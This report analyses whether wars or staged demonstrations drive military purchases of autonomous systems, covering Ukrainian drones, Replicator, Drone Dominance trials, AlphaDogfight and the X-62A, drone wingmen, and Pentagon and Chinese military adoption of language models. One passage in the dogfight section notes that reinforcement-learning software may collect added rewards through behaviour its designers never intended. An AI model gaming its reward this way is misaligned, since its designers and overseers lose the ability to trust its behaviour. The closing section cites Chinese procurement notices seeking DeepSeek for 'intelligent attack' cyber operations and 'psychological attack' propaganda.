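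Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that terminal guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one hit from n drones is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 90 percent chance of a hit, a unit would need 15 drones at a success rate of 15 percent, but only two at 75 percent. Soldiers therefore have good reason to want this limited kind of autonomy, though results depend heavily on the target and the weather.

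Swarms have played a small part in the war. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used swarm software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. A swarm of three is less impressive on video than one of 200, but these swarms had to work against an enemy. One drone scouted while the other two carried bombs and calculated when to drop them, and a person still approved the attack.

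In Operation Spiderweb, the best-known drone attack of the war, Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters on June 1, 2025, from trucks parked near Russian air bases. That is close to the number in CETC's second flight, but the quadcopters were not a swarm. President Volodymyr Zelensky said each one had its own operator, whereas the main attraction of a swarm is that one person can control many drones. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and ten of those destroyed. The surprise depended mainly on smuggling the drones deep into Russia, which took about a year and a half of preparation.

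The day after Spiderweb, General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, cited the attack as an example of how quickly technology was changing the battlefield. On June 6 President Trump signed an executive order that called for the military to buy low-cost American drones. Five days is too short to draft such an order from scratch, so Spiderweb could at most have added urgency to a policy already in preparation.

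### Replicator

Almost two years earlier, on August 28, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had announced Replicator, the Pentagon's first big effort to buy cheap autonomous systems. It aimed to field thousands of "attritable" systems, meaning ones the military could afford to lose, by August 2025. Hicks justified it mainly by China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, but she also cited the commercial technology that was helping Ukraine. Ukraine had already used the first weapon the Pentagon named for the program, the Switchblade 600, against Russia.

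A second phase followed in September 2024 to defend bases against small drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Eight months earlier, a drone had killed three American soldiers at an outpost in Jordan. The link between combat and demand is unusually clear here because the new phase addressed the same danger.

By the August 2025 deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. Its former director, T.S. Allen, called the result "mission accomplished" in an interview with Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, but he was counting thousands more that the Pentagon had put on contract. Contracts would be a reasonable measure of demand, but Replicator's stated goal was to field the drones.

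The exact number remains classified. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. Hicks had announced this aim at the start, so the claim is not merely an excuse for missing the target, but it is much harder to check. Responsible Statecraft reported continuing technical problems and unclear costs.

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes Replicator's trouble partly to its lack of a permanent home and steady funding. Evidence from a war had helped Replicator find a sponsor, but the program faced the same budget problems as a prototype from a staged event.

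### Drone Dominance: the trial decides the order

In a July 2025 memo telling units to buy and train with small drones, Hegseth wrote that drones were causing most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. That December, the Pentagon launched the Drone Dominance program with $1 billion from a budget law Congress had passed that summer. Under the original plan, four competitions called Gauntlets would lead to purchases of about 340,000 drones over two years. The number of suppliers would fall from 12 to five and the price of a drone from $5,000 to $2,300, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. By June 2026, the Pentagon was aiming for more than 200,000 drones at about $3,000 each, according to its *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*.

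The program removes the usual gap between a demonstration and a purchase because the money is available before the companies arrive, and a company's ranking determines the size of its order. Military operators fly the drones, and in the first Gauntlet they had only a two-hour training session with each system, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. This makes it harder for a company to use an expert pilot to hide that its drone is difficult to fly. The ranking combines flight results, the operators' opinions and the company's ability to manufacture (DroneLife, 2026).

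The second Gauntlet took place in late summer 2026. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) is the source for most of its results, and *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) is the source for the first Gauntlet's delivery figures.

| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Fort Benning, Georgia | Fort Carson, Colorado |
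| Companies | 25 invited | 19 took part |
| Companies chosen | 11 | 9 |
| Drones | About 30,000 announced; 22,320 listed as ordered in August | About 60,000 planned |
| Range | 24 percent of drones reached 10 km | All 11 models in the long-distance trial reached 15 km |

Neros Technologies, a California startup founded by drone racers, won the close-quarters part of Gauntlet 2, came third in the long-distance part, and received an order for 14,000 drones. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-distance part and received an order for 8,000 (Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*).

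A Gauntlet provides much better evidence than a publicity video. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, an average of about 81 per model. If a drone succeeded on 75 percent of 81 flights, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. That many flights can distinguish a good drone from a bad one, but not always second place from third, even though that difference in rank can change an order by thousands of drones. Officials called the first ranking a "snapshot" of how the invited companies performed on particular missions, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Three of the nine winners in Gauntlet 2 had missed out on orders in Gauntlet 1. They may have improved their drones, or the different missions may have suited them better.

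The trials still lack an enemy who studies a drone and changes tactics to defeat it. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that officials planned to add jamming and GPS loss to the second Gauntlet, but the results they publicized were about range and the number of flights. Without success rates under jamming, outsiders can't judge whether the drones would do better than those failing in Ukraine.

The competitions have rewarded only modest autonomy so far. A human pilot controlled the top-scoring drone in Gauntlet 1, the Shrike 10 Fiber, through an optical cable. Neros's winning model, the Archer AI, has terminal guidance. The Pentagon calls the drones it wants "artificial intelligence-enabled," but a drone that works like the Archer is only semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from the senior reviews.

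Success in the trials also did not guarantee delivery. The winners of Gauntlet 1 were supposed to deliver all their drones within four and a half months. More than five months after the competition, they had delivered 13,440, or 60 percent of those listed as ordered, and some of these were still waiting for inspection. Only three of the 11 companies had finished. According to Roblin, the probable cause was a shortage of motors, batteries and other parts that comply with an American ban on Chinese components. Ukraine and Russia build millions of FPV drones a year, largely from Chinese parts. The delays show that American companies can't yet match the low cost and large numbers that made these drones attractive in Ukraine. They don't mean that the program has failed, because the Pentagon had expected shortages and wanted its orders to persuade suppliers to expand.

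### The 2027 budget

Most of the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon wants for autonomous warfare under DAWG depends on a bill that may not pass. Only $1 billion is in the Pentagon's regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest would have to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. In November 2026, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill for defense was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

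The Senate's draft spending bill would put some of the money into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion in the bill for drones and defenses against them, including $3 billion in additional funding for DAWG. If Congress also approves the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would have about $4 billion. That is 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted, but almost 18 times what the group received for 2026.

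The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for continuing needs with one-time money, but not to buying drones. It notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress approved them. It also complains that lessons from recent battlefields reach American training and doctrine slowly and incompletely. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if the reconciliation bill fails. Such cuts would be a stronger sign of demand than the funding request, because the Pentagon would have to give up other weapons to buy drones.

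### Whether combat moves budgets more than displays

The answers to the four questions are quite different for the displays and the wars. The Pentagon was already developing Perdix before its public flight. It did not cite the flight in later programs, and no large purchase followed. The Chinese displays had even less visible effect on American buying. Hicks was worried about the size of China's forces, which would have been a concern even without swarm videos.

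Before Russia's invasion in 2022, the US military bought small attack drones in modest numbers and had no public requirement for tens of thousands of cheap ones. In his memo, Hegseth cites the war in Ukraine as a reason to buy them. The Pentagon announced Replicator 18 months after the invasion, and Drone Dominance now has orders, deliveries and a schedule. This sequence is the closest match so far to the pattern that would reveal a demonstration effect.

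The Pentagon's demand for drones also had other causes. Fear of a war over Taiwan had been growing for years, commercial drones had become cheaper, and a new administration wanted to support American manufacturers. Iran's drone attacks on American forces made the need more urgent. Ukraine probably had the most influence on the choice of weapon. China's military growth could have led the Pentagon to buy more missiles or submarines, but the war in Ukraine gave it a strong reason to buy small, expendable drones.

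*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) similarly argues that smaller wars in general are likely to speed up military competition in AI, by demonstrating what works and spreading it to others. The paper judges the direction of this effect, not its size. It also points out that governments are not the only audience. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. However, the increase in attacks began before those reports, and piloting skill has spread more than AI so far.

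Comparing staged displays with combat is not entirely fair, because Perdix appeared in one short video, whereas Ukraine has produced new footage every day for years. Combat reveals needs as well as capabilities. An officer who watches a tank burn in Ukraine learns that American tanks need protection, whereas the Perdix video showed only that small drones can fly together. Staged events might lead to more spending if buyers attached budgets to them, as they did with the Gauntlets, but those budgets existed in large part because of the war in Ukraine.

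### How buyers misread wars

A war can mislead buyers as badly as a staged event. European officers who observed the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 saw infantry suffer terrible losses against machine guns and trenches. Many still concluded that determined infantry could win by attacking, because the Japanese often had. They gave too much weight to evidence that supported what they already believed, and their armies suffered heavy losses in 1914 as a result.

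The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2023 that new technology had changed the fighting in Ukraine less than many people thought. Tank losses were comparable to those in earlier major wars, and the results of attacks still depended largely on how well each side used its forces. FPV drones have since become more numerous, which weakens his argument about losses. Generalizing from Ukraine is still risky, however, because neither side there controls the air, the front moves slowly, and drones partly make up for shortages of artillery shells and soldiers. American commanders expect to have more air power and may face different shortages.

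A war over Taiwan would differ from the war in Ukraine most clearly in distance. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest point, far beyond the 15 kilometers that drones covered in Gauntlet 2. Troops already on the island could use such drones against a landing, but they would need to have them before the fighting began, since a blockade could stop resupply. The Pentagon has made DAWG responsible for larger one-way attack drones and left small FPV drones to Drone Dominance, according to a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). This division suggests that the Pentagon knows the small drones used at Ukraine's front will not be enough in the Pacific. But the FPV drones that the war in Ukraine made famous have more secure funding, because Drone Dominance already has its money and DAWG is still waiting for most of what the Pentagon requested.

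## From a simulated dogfight to the Air Force's drone wingmen

The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones to fly beside its crewed fighters. It calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and expects to pay somewhat less than $30 million for each, about 10,000 times the price of the small drones in the Gauntlet competitions. A pilot in a nearby fighter will give a drone broad instructions, and the drone's software will fly it.

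In August 2020, DARPA broadcast a contest in which software beat an experienced fighter pilot five times in a row in a simulator. Less than four years later, the Air Force chose two companies to build prototype drone wingmen. The contest may have influenced that decision, but the Air Force had been considering drone wingmen since at least 2009.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, led into Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger DARPA program that aimed to build pilots' trust in combat software. DARPA started with the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, because pilots have to master it before more complicated missions. Eight teams, the smallest with four people, took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

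DARPA wanted the AlphaDogfight Trials to draw an audience as well as produce a result. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the contest, staged it like a video game tournament, with commentators in a studio (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). The final drew more than 440,000 views on YouTube. The program's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the goal was to earn the respect of a fighter pilot and eventually of fighter pilots in general (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020).

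On the last day, Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its software then faced an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's advanced weapons course. The software won all five fights, usually with accurate shots as the two jets first came together. Banger survived these early passes only in the fifth, by maneuvering hard out of the plane of the fight.

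Heron trained its software by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and is adjusted to favor those that earn a higher numerical reward. Heron's engineers said the software had gained the equivalent of at least 12 years of flying experience. The runner-up used the same general method, which *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains in detail.

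The main difficulty was that the simulator rewarded only damage to the opponent. An untrained program that never pointed its jet's nose at the other jet would receive no reward and learn nothing. Lockheed's team therefore added smaller rewards for steps that usually lead to a good attack. It trained three networks separately, each for a different part of a fight, and then a fourth to choose which of the three should fly at any moment. However, DeMay and colleagues point out that software may learn to collect added rewards through behavior its designers never intended.

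### What the simulator left out

The simulator counted damage whenever the target was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the attacker's nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, where d was the distance in feet, so a second of good aim at 500 feet did five times as much damage as a second at 2,500 feet. The simulator did not model individual bullets, so ammunition never ran out and shots took no time to arrive.

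This scoring favored software in head-on passes. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour close from 3,000 to 500 feet in 1.4 seconds. In that time, Lockheed's software could adjust its controls about 70 times, while a person could make only a few corrections.

Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the jets could collide. Defense News reported that Banger used tactics similar to those F-16 pilots normally practice, while the software had not yet learned the training rules. In a war, a drone might reasonably take such a shot, since a collision would kill nobody aboard. But pilots who expected the attack would have time to develop a defense, whereas Banger had only five fights to find one.

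The simulator also gave the software the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation. A real aircraft has to estimate these from sensors, which an enemy can jam or deceive. At 1,000 feet, a cone two degrees wide is about 35 feet across, so an error of a few dozen feet in the estimated position could make the shot miss.

Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, raises two other objections from a former Navy pilot's perspective. Both sides flew F-16s, although differences between aircraft matter a great deal in a dogfight. Banger also wore a virtual reality headset and felt none of the g-forces that wear down a pilot in a tight turn. This may have helped Banger, since software would not tire in a real jet either. The one-on-one format left out wingmen, missiles and the chance of an unseen third aircraft.

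Five wins are a small sample, too. Software that won only 55 percent of its fights against Banger would still have a 5 percent chance of winning five in a row (0.55⁵). Lockheed's software also beat a graduate of the weapons course 5–0, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but that match took place in the same simulator. The results are good evidence that reinforcement learning could master this particular game. DARPA was fairly open about the limits, and Javorsek said the software had beaten a pilot "in this limited environment."

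### Flying the software in a real jet

ACE next put this kind of software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force had used since the 1990s to imitate other aircraft. An upgrade completed in 2022 let experimental software fly the jet while pilots on board could still switch it off.

The software first flew the X-62A in December 2022. By September 2023, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Engineers sometimes revised the software within a day or loaded a new version while the jet was in the air. They had to add safety rules that the simulator contest had not enforced, such as limits that keep a pilot from damaging the jet.

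In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. It began with defensive maneuvers, then made attacks in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. In some fights it started from a disadvantage. Two safety pilots monitored the software and switched between versions of it, but they never had to take over during the dogfights.

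The flights showed that software trained by machine learning could fly a fighter through hard maneuvers near another aircraft while staying within safety limits. The test team considered this more important than winning. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, described dogfighting as a problem to solve on the way to testing all kinds of autonomous systems.

Twenty-one flights are too few to prove that the software was dependable. Even if the safety pilots never intervened, software that required intervention on 13 percent of flights would have about a 5 percent chance of completing all 21 without it (0.87²¹). The software also changed frequently between December and September, which weakens the evidence further. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the school, said there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. Moscioni reports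 that a general at Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, later said AI could do "unexpected things" in the air.

More recent tests address one of the simulator's biggest omissions. In April 2026 the X-62A used an infrared sensor pod to make 27 practice intercepts of a training jet in eight flights, according to Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts*. The program also plans to add a radar.

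### A public trial with a secret score

DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024, seven months after holding them. They refused to give the win-loss record, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests.

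Hefron had a point. The team was testing several versions of the software, and some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage, so a single total would have lumped together good and bad software and easy and hard fights. Secrecy also keeps rivals from judging how worried to be, and the record may also have been embarrassing.

Officials' silence suggests a poor record only to the extent that they would have published a good one. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a one in two chance that the software won most of its fights. If officials would publish a good record half the time and a bad one never, their silence should lower that estimate to one in three. If they would have kept any record secret, the estimate should not change. DARPA announced the 5–0 simulator result within a week, which makes the later silence slightly suspicious, but that score revealed much less about a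 real aircraft than the later record would have.

The public can therefore treat the X-62A flights as evidence of safe flying, but not of superior fighting. Air Force officials planning the wingman program could presumably see the full results, so the secrecy did not necessarily weaken the flights' influence on them, though it makes that influence harder for anyone else to trace.

### Where the wingman program came from

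The dates below put the dogfighting research beside the Air Force's plans for wingmen.

| Date | Dogfighting software | Drone wingmen |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | | Air Force plan describes "loyal wingman" drones |
| 2019 | First AlphaDogfight trial | Skyborg project begins |
| August 2020 | Heron's software beats Banger 5–0 | |
| September 2021 | | General warns that the fighter fleet would fail against China |
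| December 2022 | Software first flies the X-62A | |
| March 2023 | | Air Force makes its first large budget request for CCA |
| September 2023 | X-62A fights a crewed F-16 | |
| January 2024 | | Five companies receive design contracts |
| April 2024 | Air Force announces the dogfights | Air Force chooses Anduril and General Atomics |
| May 2, 2024 | Air Force secretary rides in the X-62A | |
| August 2025 | | First CCA prototype flies |
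| June 2026 | | Air Force awards production contracts |

Skyborg, which began a year before Banger's defeat, was the most direct forerunner of CCA. Its engineers developed software that could fly several types of drone, and in one experiment two drones flew with crewed F-22 fighters. Frank Kendall, who became Air Force secretary in 2021, called Skyborg a foundation for CCA and said the new program was not "starting from zero," according to Moscioni.

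The Air Force also had a military reason to want more aircraft. In September 2021 General Mark Kelly, who led its combat command, warned that the existing fighter fleet "will not succeed" in plausible conflicts with China over Taiwan. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* begins with this warning. With drones that cost a third as much as an F-35, the Air Force could enlarge its fleet without training a pilot for each new aircraft. Kendall's planning figure was 1,000 drones, two for each of 500 advanced fighters.

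In January 2024 the Air Force gave design contracts to Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build aircraft for testing, and it planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024).

The publicity for the X-62A dogfights came about a week before this choice but is unlikely to have affected it. The Air Force had known the results for months and was choosing airframes rather than software. Its list of ACE's industry partners included Lockheed Martin, which lost, but neither of the winners.

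### Secretary Kendall's ride

On May 2, 2024, Kendall spent an hour in the front seat of the X-62A as it flew at more than 550 miles per hour and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16. The Air Force invited reporters from the Associated Press and NBC to watch. The Air Force said neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls.

The Air Force had chosen Anduril and General Atomics the month before, so the ride could not have caused that choice. It may still have helped build trust. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *PHOTOS* called it a "high-profile show of confidence" and quoted Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot, who said the ride demonstrated Kendall's faith in the software. Penney worked for a research institute that, like the magazine, belongs to an association that promotes air power.

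A ride is more convincing than a speech because the passenger could be hurt if the software fails. But the safety pilot could switch off the software, so Kendall faced much less danger than the headlines suggested. The ride was also better evidence of the jet's safety than of a drone's ability to make good decisions in a war.

Fighter pilots probably learned little from Kendall's ride. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programs, says trust comes from "sets and reps," according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*. Pilots who tried controlling the drones wanted as much information and control as possible at first, then asked for less as they gained confidence through practice, much of it in simulators. Kendall appears to agree that his ride did not settle the question of trust. In July 2026, after leaving office, he argued that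 trust was now the critical issue for CCA and suggested sending the drones to Red Flag, a major air combat exercise, according to MiGFlug's *The Drones Are Coming to Red Flag* (2026).

Kendall clearly had Congress in mind too, since he told senators about the planned ride at a budget hearing on April 9. Senate appropriators later recommended more than $551 million for CCA development in fiscal 2025. But the Air Force had submitted its request before the ride, and a program about to build prototypes would have needed more money anyway. The flight made plenty of headlines, but there is no good measure of whether it changed public opinion. Its most plausible effect was inside the Air Force, where officers saw that their secretary would stand behind the technology.

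### Production, a crash and unfinished tests

The program's budget grew quickly after 2024. The Air Force asked for $789.4 million for fiscal 2026, most of it through that year's reconciliation bill, according to Ground News' *Majority of CCA Spending in FY-26 Relies on Reconciliation*. For fiscal 2027, it asked for about $1.4 billion for development and nearly $1 billion to buy aircraft, together about three times the 2026 request. In December 2025, it gave nine companies early design contracts for a second group of drones.

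General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, made its first flight in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed later that year. On April 6, 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert shortly after takeoff. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new design for the prototype. The fault had nothing to do with tactics, so a dogfighting contest would not have revealed it.

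The YFQ-42A was flying again by May 21, after a software fix. An Air Force unit had meanwhile continued an exercise with Anduril's drone. According to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Helfrich said the response to the crash supported the Air Force's decision to accept more risk in testing to reduce risk in operations.

On June 17, less than four weeks after test flights resumed and four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies. It intends to buy at least 150 drones from them by the end of the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that the Air Force had first invited new bids from all five original companies. Helfrich said the crash did not affect the decision to hire two builders. The drones' exact price and the X-62A's record are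 both secret.

The Air Force is buying the software separately from the aircraft. It approved six suppliers and funded Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI for the first of two six-month competitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It expects to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the aircraft. It plans to field a basic version first and improve it in service.

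The U.S. Air Force is deliberately starting production while testing continues, a practice known as concurrency. A slide in its *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* presentation reads "Schedule is sacred – Concurrency is expected." Early production gets aircraft to pilots sooner, but if a test reveals a flaw, the Air Force may have to repair drones it has already bought.

Weapons tests continued after the production decision. The Air Force announced a live-fire test in July. Later in the year, General Atomics' drone fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay, as Stassis (2026) reported on December 1 in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Because the target existed only in software, the shot could show that the missile left the bay cleanly, but not that it would hit an enemy aircraft.

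Although these tests remain, the Air Force announced in September a goal of at least 500 CCAs by 2032, more than it had recently planned, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). Companies are also investing in hope of later orders. *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* (Rogoway, 2026) reported in October that Northrop Grumman, which lost in 2024, had since flown a rival drone called Talon Blue.

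### Whether the contest created the demand

The timing fits a demonstration effect reasonably well. In 2020 the Air Force had a plan and a research project for wingmen, but no known requirement for a large fleet. Its first large budget request for CCA came about two and a half years after the AlphaDogfight final, long enough for a new idea to get through the budget process.

In September 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper also cited the software's AlphaDogfight victory and promised a contest with real aircraft by 2024. But ACE's original plan was to move from simulators to small drones and then to full-size jets, so Esper was promoting work already underway. The Air Force's announcement of the 2026 contracts credits "decades" of work on semi-autonomous flight and mentions neither AlphaDogfight nor the X-62A.

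The contest most clearly influenced who supplies the software. Shield AI bought Heron Systems in 2021, provided the software for Kendall's flight, and was one of the three companies that received money for the software competition in 2026. Winning the contest may have helped Heron attract a buyer. But Anduril and Collins reached the same stage without competing in AlphaDogfight, so the Air Force would have had suppliers without the contest.

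CCA also has good explanations that do not involve the contest. The Air Force feared losing a war with China and could not afford enough crewed fighters. Drones in Ukraine made uncrewed aircraft look more useful just as the program was taking shape. Heron's software mastered gunfights at 2,000 feet, but the Air Force mainly had other work in mind for CCAs, which may carry missiles, jam radars or scout ahead of crewed fighters.

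The evidence therefore suggests that the trials supported a program the Air Force already wanted. Without them, it would probably still have bought drone wingmen at about the same time. The trials may have had more effect on how those drones fly. Before 2020, the military mostly used fixed-rule software for flight control. The AlphaDogfight entries ranged from rule-based programs to pure machine learning, and the top two both used reinforcement learning. Test flights of the X-62A then gave the Air Force reason to believe that such software could fly safely outside a simulator.

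The program also had an advantage over the strike drone the Navy once planned to develop from the X-47B because, like the Navy's tanker, it gave pilots little reason to object. DARPA and the Air Force consistently presented the software as a partner for pilots, and a wingman leaves a pilot in command.

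## Releases by AI companies: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude Mythos

Almost six years passed between the simulated dogfight of 2020 and the Air Force's first production contracts for drone wingmen. Software that runs in a web browser can reach soldiers much sooner. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text in ordinary language, on November 30, 2022, and an officer could have used it to summarize a report the same day.

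DARPA's races and dogfights displayed prototypes that no service could order, whereas a commercial release is a working product. Civilian customers pay for its upkeep, so its maker can survive a long wait for a military contract. Officers can also try it on their own work and learn more than they would from a video. But what they learn applies mainly to that work, since a model that drafts good memos may still be bad at judging whether a truck is a military target.

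Even a finished product faces some obstacles. Staff who paste sensitive material into a public website send it outside the military's control, so the software has to run on approved networks. The company's terms may also forbid what the military wants to do.

### ChatGPT and the Pentagon's chatbots

The Pentagon had been buying AI since at least Project Maven in 2017, but it had no known requirement for a general-purpose chatbot before ChatGPT. In August 2023, a little over eight months after ChatGPT's release, Deputy Secretary Hicks set up Task Force Lima to study where the military could safely use generative AI (software that produces text, images or code). In September, the Space Force told its members to stop using web-based generative AI tools on government computers until it had reviewed the security risks, which suggests that some were already using them without waiting for the task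 force's advice.

The task force closed in December 2024. Its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, had $100 million in research money from fiscal 2024 and 2025 for trials. In June 2025 OpenAI, which had banned military uses of its models until January 2024, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won contracts with the same ceiling a month later. These figures are the most the Pentagon can spend, so they overstate firm demand. The dates still fit a demonstration effect well, with a study in the first year and new money in the second and third.

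In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. The site grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million by mid-June, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported a total of almost 1.7 million two weeks later.

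Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, which would mean about half of everyone with access used the site every day. The figure more likely counts people who had used it at least once. Some of them had little choice, as one official said team members could not bring in any work they had not run through AI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

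ChatGPT joined the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31, 2026, along with xAI's Grok. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both were cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon promoted its version of ChatGPT as "a familiar commercial experience" and expected staff to use it for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration. Many of them had already learned to use ChatGPT through its public version, an advantage that racing robots did not have.

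The approved version arrived three years and nine months after the public one and was still less useful in some ways. Another official, who paid privately for Anthropic's model, Claude, told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home. The models on government systems could not connect to an inbox or other software. The time saving is one person's estimate, but it suggests that demand keeps growing because staff can compare the military's tools with newer ones every evening.

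### Chinese military requests for DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that good AI might need fewer of its chips. DeepSeek's publication of R1's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds, mattered more to armed forces. Anyone can download the weights and then run the model on private computers without an internet connection, a contract or DeepSeek's consent.

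By March, a Chinese military unit was asking for DeepSeek by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* described several such requests in April 2026, using the same collection of procurement notices as CSET's wider study.

| Date of notice | What the buyer wanted |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A practice network for cyber operations that works with "DeepSeek and other large models" and can carry out "intelligent attack" |
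| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research on radar-type and infrared signals, using DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen |
| August 2025 | A DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images |
| Not given | A DeepSeek-based command system for an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster" |
| Not given | A DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack" |

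The request for a vehicle cluster bears most directly on autonomous systems. McFaul and Bresnick think such a system could help coordinate drone swarms. They do not say how many vehicles the cluster would have or whether the vehicles would carry weapons. It is also unclear whether the model would steer the vehicles or only turn a commander's orders into tasks. Turning orders into tasks is more plausible, because a large language model often takes a second or more to respond. A drone flying at 20 meters per second would travel 40 meters during a two-second delay, so faster software has to do the steering.

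Counts of the notices differ. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. DroneXL (2025), citing the same research group, counted a dozen from 2025 and only one that named Qwen. Reuters, in a report in the Taipei Times (2025), found similar demand but could not verify all the notices Cheung had seen. Even dozens would be a tiny share of the roughly 25,000 notices posted on the military's procurement site each day, although most of those presumably have nothing to do with AI.

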